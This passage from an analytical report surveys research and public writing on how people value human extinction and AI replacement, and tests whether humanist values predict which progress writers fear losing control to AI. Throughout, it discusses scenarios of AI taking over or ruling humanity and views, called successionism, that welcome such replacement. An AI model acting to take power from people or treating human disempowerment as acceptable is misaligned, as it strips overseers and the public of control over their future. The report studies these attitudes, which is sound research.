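3. A catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

Most people ranked the outcomes, from best to worst, as nobody dying, 80 percent of people dying, and everyone dying. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference in badness was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. The first difference involves far more deaths, but only the second involves the loss of humanity's future. Anyone who thinks the second difference is greater must care about more than the number of deaths.

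The researchers gave different versions of the choice to 1,251 British and 855 American adults. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another people became unable to have children instead of dying. A third version reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. In the last, if humanity survives, it goes on to "a future which is better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression. The researchers gave only the plain version or the one with the very good future to two smaller groups, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk (the risk of catastrophes such as extinction) the most important cause. The table gives the share who thought the last step was worse.

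| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Most members of the public seem to have thought mainly about the deaths until the researchers drew their attention to the future. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78 percent called extinction bad, and those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (correlation 0.51). So how bad a person thinks extinction would be depends partly on what they expect the future to be like. Someone who expects the human future to be miserable could be calm about extinction and still judge everything by human well-being.

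The people devoted to reducing existential risk answered very differently from everyone else, which suggests that people alarmed about extinction may differ from others in their values as well as their forecasts. But only 28 people in this group answered the follow-up question in the plain version, and Schubert and colleagues recruited its members through an effective altruism newsletter and online forums about existential risk, where they may have learned to see extinction this way.

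None of the versions includes a successor. In the version with the very good future, extinction also means that "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever", so a humanist and a successionist could both call it a disaster, for different reasons. The sterility version comes closest to Shiller's proposal, because humanity ends without anyone being killed. Among Americans, the difference between that version and the plain one was small enough to be due to chance.

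The follow-up question also left out everyone who did not rank extinction last, including 44 of the 257 British participants who saw the plain version. Some of them probably misread the instructions. Others may have thought that a world without people would be better, and a study of successionism would need to include them.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people whether extinction within 100 years would be good, bad or neither. It was called bad by 69 percent of 185 people in one American sample, 66 percent of 251 in another, and 70 percent of 143 people in China. Between 6.5 and 9.1 percent called it good, or 12 to 17 people in each sample. Most participants were imagining a catastrophe with great suffering, not a contented last generation. They thought painless extinction would be less bad,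 but still bad on average.

One of these participants' main reasons was that extinction would mean the loss of all human progress. Machines could preserve much of that progress if it means accumulated science and art, but not if it means better human lives, so this answer does not show which view of progress the participants hold.

Coleman and colleagues also tested whether people set priorities by weighing how likely extinction is. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. Answering the city question first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but those participants gave preventing extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other causes than the other half did. If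 people don't decide how much to worry by multiplying probability by badness, we can't infer how bad they think extinction would be from how much they worry about it.

### Whether consciousness makes AI more welcome

No published experiment seems to vary whether humanity's replacement is conscious, kind or descended from us. The nearest evidence concerns conscious AI in general. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about AI with "subjective experience", the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view.

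Faggella would welcome an AI with subjective experience more than one without it, but the public was wary. Forty-one percent of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build such AI, and 31 percent disagreed. Among the researchers, 17 percent agreed and 59 percent disagreed. Both groups tended to think that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, the public by 59 percent to 14 and the researchers by 46 percent to 25.

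Both groups thought that an AI with experiences should be accountable for its actions, and they somewhat supported protecting it. They were least willing to give it autonomy or political rights such as the vote. These answers fit a humanism of the species better than a humanism of persons, but they don't show which one people hold. A person could think conscious machines are more dangerous to us than unconscious ones and still think a world run by conscious machines would be worth more.

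Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers did not think that any of the abilities on the list required it. If the researchers are right, an impartialist who accepted the public's view might wrongly conclude from the machines' novels and court judgments that they had subjective experience and could enjoy the future.

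The wording of such questions may matter a great deal. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,500 people in 2021 and 2023 for *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* and found that 69 percent supported a ban on sentient AI and 63 percent a ban on AI smarter than humans. But only 31 percent of the public in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience. "Sentient" may sound more threatening than "subjective experience", or the samples may have differed.

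Opposition to posthuman futures can also have religious roots. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* reports that the people most hesitant about uploading minds to computers were the most spiritual. They tended to believe in an afterlife and to feel strongly that they mattered in the universe. The study can't explain the link, but it supports the suspicion that many people dislike these futures for reasons other than human well-being.

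### Polls on control and superintelligence

Recent American polls show widespread alarm about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

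Some people who favour technology also want human control. In the October poll, about half of adults said that promoting technological innovation was highly important, while 80 percent said the same of human control. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30 percent must have called both important. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI and wanted to slow its development rather than stop it.

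But like the endorsements of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, these answers don't reveal people's reasons. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own. To find out whether he would also reject a kind AI government, a pollster would have to ask him whether an AI should rule if it governed better than people do and kept everyone safe.

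Slight evidence suggests that alarm is not limited to people with a human-centred standard. A comment on *A reflection on the posts I have written*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a survey in which people who gave AI risk a lower priority also agreed less with a statement about digital minds. If that statement expressed moral concern for such minds, then people who cared more about them also tended to worry more about AI. This would make sense for an impartialist who feared that the wrong machines would take over.

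### Whether optimists and pessimists disagree about values

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks of AI. It covered 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each guest's reasoning into a conclusion and its premises, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They also filled in premises the guest left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

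Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk. Of these, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared each optimist's reasoning with each pessimist's, even if the two had never met, and found 7,526 pairs whose conclusions could not both be true. The models then looked for each pair's root disagreements, those that didn't depend on any other disagreement between the two. On average, 40 percent of a pair's root disagreements were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about facts and 11 percent about values.

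The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that people can manage the dangers of AI, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that controlling superintelligence permanently is impossible. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

This is fairly good evidence that forecasts divide these guests more than values do, and it counts against the hypothesis as a general explanation of who is alarmed. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if values did vary. If nearly all the guests think extinction would be terrible, that belief can't explain why only some of them are worried, just as smoking can't explain why only some people get lung cancer in a town where everyone smokes.

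The models may also have made the guests' values look more alike than they are. Guests left about 42 percent of the value premises unstated. When a model fills in why someone fears extinction, or doesn't, it will probably supply the usual belief that extinction is bad, even for the rare guest who privately disagrees. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method can detect conflicts of values. In the debate about AI companions, about a third of the root disagreements were about values, because speakers differed on whether a relationship with a machine could be as good as one with a person. They add that opposing experts who spent months discussing AI risk face to face also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

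Sorting guests into optimists and pessimists also groups together people who expect different outcomes. A guest who expects machines to replace us and looks forward to it counts as an optimist, and so does LeCun, who expects people to stay in charge. A researcher testing the hypothesis would have to separate them. The subject did come up on the podcast, since the study's appendix includes a theme on AI as humanity's protector or successor.

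### What a probability leaves out

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5 percent chance. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of all respondents gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10 percent chance.

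In answer to one question, half of respondents put the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5 percent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the question. For this report, the problem is that the question combines two outcomes that people may value very differently, and measures only how likely respondents think they are. Two researchers could both answer 10 percent even if one fears the outcome and the other hopes for it.

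The survey's question about good and bad outcomes doesn't solve this. AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* shows how 355 researchers in a smaller survey divided probability among outcomes ranging from good to bad for humanity. The 2023 survey gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. A researcher who expects people to die out peacefully and wonderful machines to follow would have to rate this as extremely bad if he followed the example, but extremely good if he followed his own standard, so either answer would be hard to interpret.

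The probabilities also varied with the wording of the questions. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not give them the same chance of being able to do every occupation until 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close.

Asking researchers what worries them most has a similar weakness. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) describes a survey of 4,260 AI researchers that University College London carried out in summer 2024. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports that only 3 percent were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. The other 97 percent could include people who thought the danger remote, people who cared more about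 immediate harms, and anyone who would welcome being replaced.

### How many AI developers accept replacement

The most specific estimate comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who wrote in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, feel okay with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. His impression is well informed, but the people who chose to discuss extinction with him may not be typical developers.

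Critch also uses "successionism" for a different group from the one in the hypothesis. He means people who expect machines to cause human extinction within our lifetimes and accept it. This would include a founder who thinks only about the next product and a misanthrope who wants to punish humanity for what it has done to other species, even if neither thinks machines are worth more than people. It would exclude someone who wanted AI to rule while people lived on.

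Jasmine Sun is a journalist who goes to AI industry parties and interviews people from the industry's different factions. In July 2026, she told Zershaaneh Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast about someone who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after superintelligence arrived. Sun did not think this view was common in the AI laboratories, but said it makes progress on policy and safety very hard.

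Samuel's judgment that the view is not fringe came from one invitation-only symposium, and Teslo's higher estimate, which was for handover, also came from conversations. None of these figures comes from a sample. They could all be roughly right, since a belief held by 5 percent of developers would be uncommon but could still matter a great deal if some of them ran companies. The 6.5 to 9.1 percent of the public who told Coleman and colleagues that extinction would be good are weak evidence for Critch's range, because the question didn't mention AI and those people may simply have disliked humanity.

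An anonymous survey could narrow the range of 1 to 10 percent at little cost. In a random sample of 500 developers, that range would be five to 50 people. Some would still hide their views, but the difference is large enough to detect.

### A survey of progress writers

None of these studies samples progress writers. A survey of them should start from a fixed list, such as everyone who has written for Works in Progress and similar magazines in the past three years, so that researchers couldn't pick writers who fitted their theory. It should also include accelerationists and AI developers for comparison.

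The survey would have to measure people's standard of value before mentioning AI, and without using the word "humanism", which nearly everyone likes. It could ask whether a distant galaxy full of alien science and art would be a good thing if no human ever learned of it, or how many years of life people would give up to keep their vote. A month later, the same people would rate several futures, assuming each was certain to happen.

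Those futures could differ in four ways:

- whether the AIs are conscious
- whether they treat people well
- whether they began as human minds or as machines
- whether people agreed to give up power

This makes 16 combinations, and each writer could rate eight of them on a scale from 0 (everyone dies and nothing follows) to 100 (people flourish and govern themselves). If a writer gave 30 to a future with unconscious AIs and 70 to the same future with conscious ones, consciousness would account for 40 points. Only afterwards would the researchers ask how likely each future was. They could then tell apart the different reasons for being calm:

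| | Thinks losing control would be terrible | Thinks losing control would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks it is likely | Alarmed | Calm because of values |
| Thinks it is unlikely | Calm because of the forecast | Calm for both reasons |

The hypothesis would be less likely to be true if humanists rated permanent rule by a kind AI near 100, or if writers who value machine minds as highly as human ones rated it near 0.

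The main practical difficulty is the small number of progress writers. If 100 replied and only ten rejected the humanist standard, one person's answer would change that group's result by ten percentage points. The survey could therefore detect only a large difference between humanists and the rest. It could still show whether writers who never mention disempowerment think it unlikely or don't mind it, because they would answer that question directly.

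## Does humanism predict which progress writers are alarmed?

Nobody has surveyed progress writers on this question, but several well-known ones have published enough about AI to allow a rough test. The test requires three facts about each writer: whether they judge the future by what it does for people, whether they expect people to lose control of the future, and how worried they are. A worried writer may fear that AI will kill us or that it will rule us, and can hold one fear without the other.

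### Optimists with a human standard

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as a political tract that champions free markets and endless growth, and attacks collectivism, institutions and attempts to manage risk. Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the ideas he thinks have demoralised society for 60 years. He also argues that AI will save lives, and that slowing it down is therefore a form of murder.

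Andreessen describes markets combined with technology as perhaps the most pro-human thing there is, because they work for us. He also believes that people "will always be the masters of technology, not mastered by technology" (Fortune, 2023). The manifesto gives no real argument for "always". In an essay a few months earlier, he had written that AI has no goals of its own and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that even obedient machines could push people aside.

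Andreessen's trust in markets doesn't solve this problem. He writes that markets "do not require people to be perfect, or even well intentioned", which is a fair point about ordinary sellers. But markets serve customers in proportion to their money, so they would serve people badly if machines had nearly all the money.

It is also unclear whether Andreessen is a humanist. He recommends the accelerationists Beff Jezos and bayeslord to his readers, although they profess no particular allegiance to biological life. Perhaps he likes their boldness without sharing their values, as Crawford did.

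Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, makes a fuller humanist case for optimism in *Superagency* (2025), a book he wrote with Greg Beato. He thinks that people who fear a new technology usually fear losing their agency, and that AI will give them more of it. Someone who can't afford a lawyer or a tutor, for example, could get legal help and tutoring from AI on a phone. "Superagency" is his word for what happens when so many people gain such abilities that even those who never use AI benefit.

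Hoffman divides people into four camps. Doomers fear that AI will destroy humanity, and gloomers expect it to eliminate jobs and do other harm soon. Zoomers want to build it with hardly any restrictions, while bloomers, including Hoffman, are optimistic but want the public involved. He favours iterative deployment, in which companies release AI early to millions of people and fix problems as users find them.

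That method works as long as people can survive the mistakes and withdraw the product. It also gives people a say mainly as users. Millions of customers can improve a chatbot without any say in whether their government lets it run the country.

Steven Pinker's views suggest that the humanist standard isn't enough to cause alarm. Crawford takes his definition of humanism from Pinker, yet Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) argues that being intelligent doesn't make a machine want to dominate anyone, and his *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) distinguishes concern for AI safety from belief in AI doom.

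Hoffman, Pinker and probably Andreessen therefore share Crawford's standard. They are calm because they don't expect a catastrophe, not because they think losing control wouldn't matter.

### Tyler Cowen's agnosticism

Cowen is harder to place because he refuses to make the forecast. In an essay for The Free Press, Cowen (2023) argued that most living Americans have spent their lives "outside of history", with physical safety and no radical technological change. He expected AI to end that period. He wrote that nobody can foresee the results of AI, just as nobody who saw the first printing presses could have foreseen modern science or the wars of religion. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" and treats human extinction as one distant possibility among many. He thinks people who argue about the subject for long become too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how a civilisation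 might end than how it holds together.

An outcome can be likely even if every route to it is unlikely. A homeowner who can't predict which window a burglar will use may still have good reason to expect a burglary. Similarly, people might lose control of AI in any of a hundred ways, each with a small probability.

Cowen considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that the calm period is ending anyway, so staying on the ground isn't an option. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", partly because he would rather Americans lead in AI than wait for China, and because he sees no prospect of international cooperation. But he supports alignment research and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

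By 2026 Cowen was drawing a less comfortable conclusion from his agnosticism. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July, Cowen (2026) said "If you're agnostic, you ought to be worried", because life is good now and things can always get worse. He still thought strong AI would probably do more good than harm. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that he had told a conference in New York that AI would change most jobs but not cause mass unemployment. At DeepMind he predicted that people would be busy for a long time rebuilding every human institution, gathering data for AIs and taking part in experiments.

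He also predicted that governments and AI would compete for legitimacy, in a messy arrangement that would not be "narrowly democratic in the traditional sense". People would insist on debating who should have authority, even if AIs could debate it better. Cowen didn't say how bad it would be if people lost that debate. He came closest when he discussed intellectuals like himself. He expects them to become rarer and isn't thrilled about it, but he wondered whether his objection was only a "greedy, selfish little intuition". Someone who distrusts his objection to his own replacement might also distrust humanity's objection to being replaced, though Cowen doesn't draw that conclusion.

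### Technologists who took the danger seriously

Vitalik Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but makes an exception for AI. In "My techno-optimism", he argues that new technology has often solved problems caused by older technology, such as smog, but only because people worked at it. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to solve the problem.

Buterin also doubts that superintelligent machines would stay obedient. ForkLog quotes him calling the science-fiction scenario in which they serve people an "incredibly unstable balance". He wants people to keep real agency over the world instead of living as pets, and suggests that humans may eventually have to connect their brains to computers to keep up. ForkLog reports that he also fears centralised power, and that he noted OpenAI, with 500 staff, already served more than 100 million people.

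His alternative is to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. He compares a good environment to mountains, where small communities are hard to conquer, and a bad one to the open steppe, which armies can sweep across. His standard hasn't changed since. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), a conversation that Andreessen's firm published in May, discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

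Michael Nielsen, a scientist who worked on AI from 2011 to 2015, came to doubt whether he should have. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) describes a personal crisis in which he considered becoming an anti-AI activist and taking his book about neural networks offline. In notes on Buterin's essay, he praised it for combining ideas that people often think conflict, such as using market forces while taking safety and equality seriously.

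Nielsen fears AI rule less than what he calls recipes for ruin, simple and cheap instructions that would let a small group with ordinary resources do catastrophic damage to humanity. We don't know of any, but in 1900 it would have seemed absurd that bringing together two lumps of metal, each small enough to carry, could destroy a city. Superintelligent AI could find such recipes much faster. An AI that did exactly as it was told would be very dangerous if a doomsday cult gave the orders, so Nielsen thinks the basic problem is how much power AI confers, whoever controls it.

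This makes him a poor fit for the hypothesis. He is alarmed, but perfect human control of AI wouldn't reassure him. He wants "a healthy, flourishing civilization", which most readers will take to mean a human one, though the phrase doesn't strictly require it.

### Noah Smith changes his mind

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, became more alarmed within a few months. In December 2025, after a serious discussion with AI safety workers at a Christmas party, he wrote that he was "not very afraid" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. Two months later, he argued in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026) that humanity's future was now mostly out of its control. His pet rabbit had accidentally bitten his finger, which made him think that a tiger would have killed him. People keep pets weaker than themselves, he wrote, but from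 now on "we'll all be sleeping next to a tiger".

When readers asked what had changed his mind, Smith replied in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that he had been in a bad mood because the rabbit was ill. He had always believed that something posthuman would replace humanity, and had imagined it would belong to "the general human family" and probably be on our side. His hopeful future resembles Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which AIs run civilisation and look after people who are no longer much use. Smith finds this wistful and somewhat sad, but not terrifying.

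Smith had, however, become much more afraid that AI would kill people. In 2023 he thought language models could do little harm because they could only talk. He hadn't foreseen that they would write software with so little human help. If AI wrote all the software for the world's farm machinery and the machines stopped, billions could starve before anyone fixed the software, because few people might still know how. His worst fear is that a terrorist will use AI and automated laboratories to create deadly new viruses.

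In September, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) wanted to make sceptics "properly scared". By November, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubted that safety debates should centre on whether AI will rapidly improve itself. His forecast of mass death changed a good deal during the year, but he still accepted a comfortable life under AI. Someone who read only the essay about the tiger might think that had changed too.

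### Alarm without a human-centred standard

The claim that only humanists will be alarmed faces two famous counterexamples. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make AI risk a public issue, doesn't insist that the future belong to humans. In a later paper with Carl Shulman, he considered digital minds that could get far more well-being than people from the same resources. They compared three ways of dividing those resources:

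- People get everything.
- The digital minds get everything.
- The digital minds get 99.99 percent, and people get 0.01 percent.

If humans kept 0.01 percent of the economy and digital minds got the rest, someone who counts only total well-being would consider this about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that ordinary people might find it more than 90 percent as good as humans keeping everything, because 0.01 percent of such an economy could be far more than humanity has today.

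Bostrom fears a future with nobody in it to benefit. In *Superintelligence* he imagines an economy that produces technological marvels but contains no conscious beings, and calls it "a Disneyland without children". He would be alarmed by the loss of human control if it led to such a future, but not simply because the new rulers weren't human.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a less clear counterexample. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), he argues that a future would be nearly worthless unless it inherited human values in detail. For example, a mind that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it for ever. Yudkowsky could accept heirs without human bodies if they inherited what matters to us. But he also criticised the Culture novels because machines make all the important decisions in them and people play only minor parts. He therefore also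 cares about human agency, and objects to the future that Smith finds merely wistful.

Yudkowsky's change of mind is better evidence than his present position. When he was young, he wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. He became alarmed when he concluded that a mind could be extremely intelligent and want something worthless. This changed his opinion of what the machines would do, and he didn't need to become a humanist first to be alarmed by it.

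### Comparing the writers

The table codes the writers based on the works described here and earlier. A question mark means the case is doubtful. The last column matters most to the hypothesis because it does not depend on how likely each writer thinks a loss of control is.

| Writer | Judges by what happens to people? | Expects people to lose control? | Alarmed? | Objects to a comfortable life under AI rule? |
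|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford | Yes | Not if they make the effort | Somewhat | Yes |
| Teslo | Yes? | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Buterin | Yes | Yes, by default | Yes | Yes |
| Hoffman | Yes | No | A little | Yes? |
| Pinker | Yes | No? | A little? | Doesn't say |
| Andreessen | Yes? | No | No | Doesn't say |
| Cowen | Mostly? | Makes no forecast | Somewhat | Doesn't say |
| Nielsen | Yes? | Unclear | Yes, about destructive power | Doesn't say |
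| Smith | Partly? | Yes | Yes, about mass death | Only mildly |
| Hanson | No | Yes, eventually | No | No |
| Sutton | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bostrom | No | It is a serious danger | Yes | Not if the AIs live well? |
| Yudkowsky | Partly? | Yes, if anyone builds superintelligence soon | Yes | Yes |

Humanism alone is a poor predictor of which progress writers are alarmed. The four clearest humanists, Crawford, Buterin, Hoffman and Pinker, range from calm to deeply worried. Their forecasts explain the difference better, since Buterin thinks people will lose control by default and the others don't.

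Humanism predicts alarm better among writers who expect AI to take over. Buterin, Hanson and Sutton all think AI will probably end up in charge unless people do something drastic. Buterin wants to prevent this, while Hanson and Sutton can accept it. The three disagree about whether humanity's control of the future is worth keeping, as the hypothesis predicts.

Smith is the hardest case for the claim that humanists will regard disempowerment as a catastrophe. He cares a great deal about whether people live or die, but he can accept a future in which they are safe, comfortable and unimportant. If he is a humanist, the claim is false. One could reply that he gives too little weight to agency to count as one, but then "humanist" would mean someone who objects to disempowerment, and the claim would be true by definition.

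Bostrom shows that the other claim is too simple, because people who don't require human heirs may still be alarmed if they expect worthless ones. We could instead say that people are alarmed when they expect to lose what they value most. That fits every writer in the table, but it would also fit someone who valued money most and expected to lose it, so we learn little about humanism from it.

The last column also has large gaps. Four of the nine progress writers don't say whether a comfortable loss of control would be bad, and three of those four are among the calmer ones. We can't tell whether they would object to it or have never had to consider it.

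### Rival explanations

#### Different forecasts

If writers differ only in their forecasts, they should agree once they imagine the same future. A recent quarrel comes close to testing this. The journalist Kelsey Piper worried that even if AI goes well and makes the world economy 100 or even 1,000 times larger, there would be "not all that much that most of us can look forward to". Hanania (2026), in *Humans Were Never in Control*, was annoyed and accused people like her of demanding the impossible. Both were discussing a future in which everyone survives and is rich, so different estimates of the chance of extinction can't explain the quarrel. They may still disagree about the factual question of whether people have ever had the control that Piper wants to preserve.

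A writer's training could also shape their forecasts. Nielsen suspects that many economists dismiss existential risk because, compared with physicists and chemists, they have little feeling for how much destructive potential matter holds, though he adds that physicists often have poor intuitions about economics. Cowen, an economist, fits this pattern, but Smith, also an economist, is now very worried about engineered viruses. To separate training from humanism, one could compare economists and physicists who hold the same values. If the physicists were still much more alarmed, training would probably matter more than humanism.

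People's investments can't show whether they expect AI to serve us or kill us. Optimists and pessimists both expect it to become extremely powerful, so both may buy the same shares. Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answers that they have often done so, advising people to buy shares in companies like Nvidia.

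#### Belief that nobody can stop it

Cowen's essay and Sutton's talks both suggest that writers might be calm about AI because they are resigned to it. We could test this by asking each writer whether they would press a button that safely stopped anyone from building superintelligence for 50 years. Someone who was only resigned would press it. The laboratory employee who told Teslo he saw no alternative to AI rule would presumably press it, since he didn't prefer that future.

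Sutton probably wouldn't stop AI's advance even if he could, because he thinks we should be proud of what is coming. Cowen asks readers a similar question, whether they would "press the button" to get a civilisation that turned away from more intelligence, and suggests that such a society might perish with or without AI. He therefore has reasons to go ahead besides thinking that we have to, and they concern what happens to people, so refusing to press the button doesn't make someone a successionist.

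#### Financial interest

Andreessen and Hoffman both invest in technology companies, which may partly explain their optimism about technology. But people who are alarmed about AI can also profit from it. Yglesias says some of the best investment advice he didn't take was to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in its shares.

The most prominent executives also called for a slowdown. Smith reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that the whole industry improve AI more slowly, and that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed. This seems to go against their companies' interests, but a coordinated slowdown might suit companies that are already ahead, and none of them would have to slow down alone.

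Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned. Karpf observes that Amodei is very worried, but not enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. This suggests that money may influence what people do more than what they believe. One could separate the effect of money from that of humanism by following people who buy or sell large stakes in AI companies. If financial interest explains their calm, they should become more alarmed after they sell, even though their standard of value stays the same.

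#### Friends and colleagues

Smith wrote about AI safety after a conversation at a party, and Teslo did so after moving to San Francisco. Smith says almost every discussion of AI safety he hears there is about whether AI will soon improve itself. Living among people who constantly talk about superintelligence must make it easier to take seriously.

Friends don't determine the answer, though. Smith grew sceptical of the discussion he kept hearing, and Teslo rejected the permanent AI rule that people around her were willing to accept. It would help to study people who move to San Francisco for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a spouse's job. If they came to think a loss of control was more likely but were no more willing to accept it, their friends would have influenced their forecasts but not their values. If they also stopped objecting to it, their values would be partly a product of the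 place.

#### Relief from a painful thought

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, argues that successionism appeals to people because it comforts them. He thinks several features of AI create mental conflict. People who build it want to see themselves as good, but many know the argument that it could cause a catastrophe. They may be sad that machines will surpass everything they are proud of, and they don't want to be on the losing side of history. They have also learned from the past few centuries that technology usually improves life, which conflicts with the idea that this technology might end it.

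An idea that resolves the conflict is likely to spread, whether or not it is true. If humanity's replacement is a noble step in cosmic evolution, an engineer who speeds it up is a hero and has nothing to feel guilty about. Kulveit doesn't think anyone has to invent the idea deliberately. People combine familiar thoughts, such as human cruelty and the inevitability of progress, and repeat the combinations that make them feel better.

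Some people do feel this discomfort. Marginal Revolution's *How will AI change what it means to be human?* (2025) quotes Avital Balwit, an Anthropic employee who used to be proud that she could write 2,000 words an hour. She feels conflicted whenever she watches Claude easily do what once made her feel "uniquely valuable". But she doesn't welcome humanity's replacement in that passage, and some successionists may never have felt the discomfort. Hanson, for example, is an economist and doesn't build AI, and Moravec welcomed robot heirs in the 1980s, when hardly anyone felt guilty about building them.

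Kulveit's account may explain calm among progress writers better than it explains successionism. AI risk mainly threatens these writers' faith in technology, which they can protect without changing their values. Kulveit lists easier ways to feel better, such as deciding that the risk is low or that good people should build AI first. Andreessen's "always" would serve the same purpose, as would a humanist's sincere belief that AI will always remain a tool.

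One could explain alarm in the same way. A person who thinks doom is almost certain can't be disappointed by more bad news, and needn't feel responsible if their efforts fail. An explanation that fits every opinion equally well gives us no reason to prefer any of them. But Kulveit's version predicts that successionism will be most common among people who both build AI and believe it is dangerous, and that they will find it less attractive after they leave the industry. If humanism is the deciding factor, people who reject it should accept succession whether or not they have anything to feel guilty about.

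### Which came first

Even a strong correlation between humanism and alarm wouldn't show that humanism causes alarm. People might first decide how they feel about AI and then choose a philosophy to match. For example, an investor who wants fewer regulations might adopt the view that technology is pro-human, and someone frightened by AI might start to put more weight on self-government.

Publication dates help a little in judging whether a writer's view of progress came before their view of AI. Cowen published his theory of growth and Pinker his defence of humanism in 2018, years before ChatGPT, so neither was responding to the present argument about AI. Hanson and Bostrom have also written about machine minds for decades. Andreessen and Hoffman set out their views in the manifesto and *Superagency* after AI had become a large business, so it is harder to tell which came first for them. The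 best evidence would be a writer who rejected the humanist standard and only later became calmer about AI, without changing any forecast, but none of the writers in the table clearly did this. Smith and the young Yudkowsky became alarmed after changing their forecasts.

Choosing famous writers creates another problem, because people become famous partly by having views that are easy to understand. Suppose there are 50 humanist writers and 50 successionists, and half of each group is alarmed, so humanism has no connection with alarm. Editors who like a simple story publish 20 of the 25 alarmed humanists and 20 of the 25 calm successionists, but only five of the 25 calm humanists and five of the 25 alarmed successionists. Among published writers, 80 percent of humanists are then alarmed, compared with 20 percent of successionists, and a reader might reasonably conclude that humanism largely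 explains who is alarmed.
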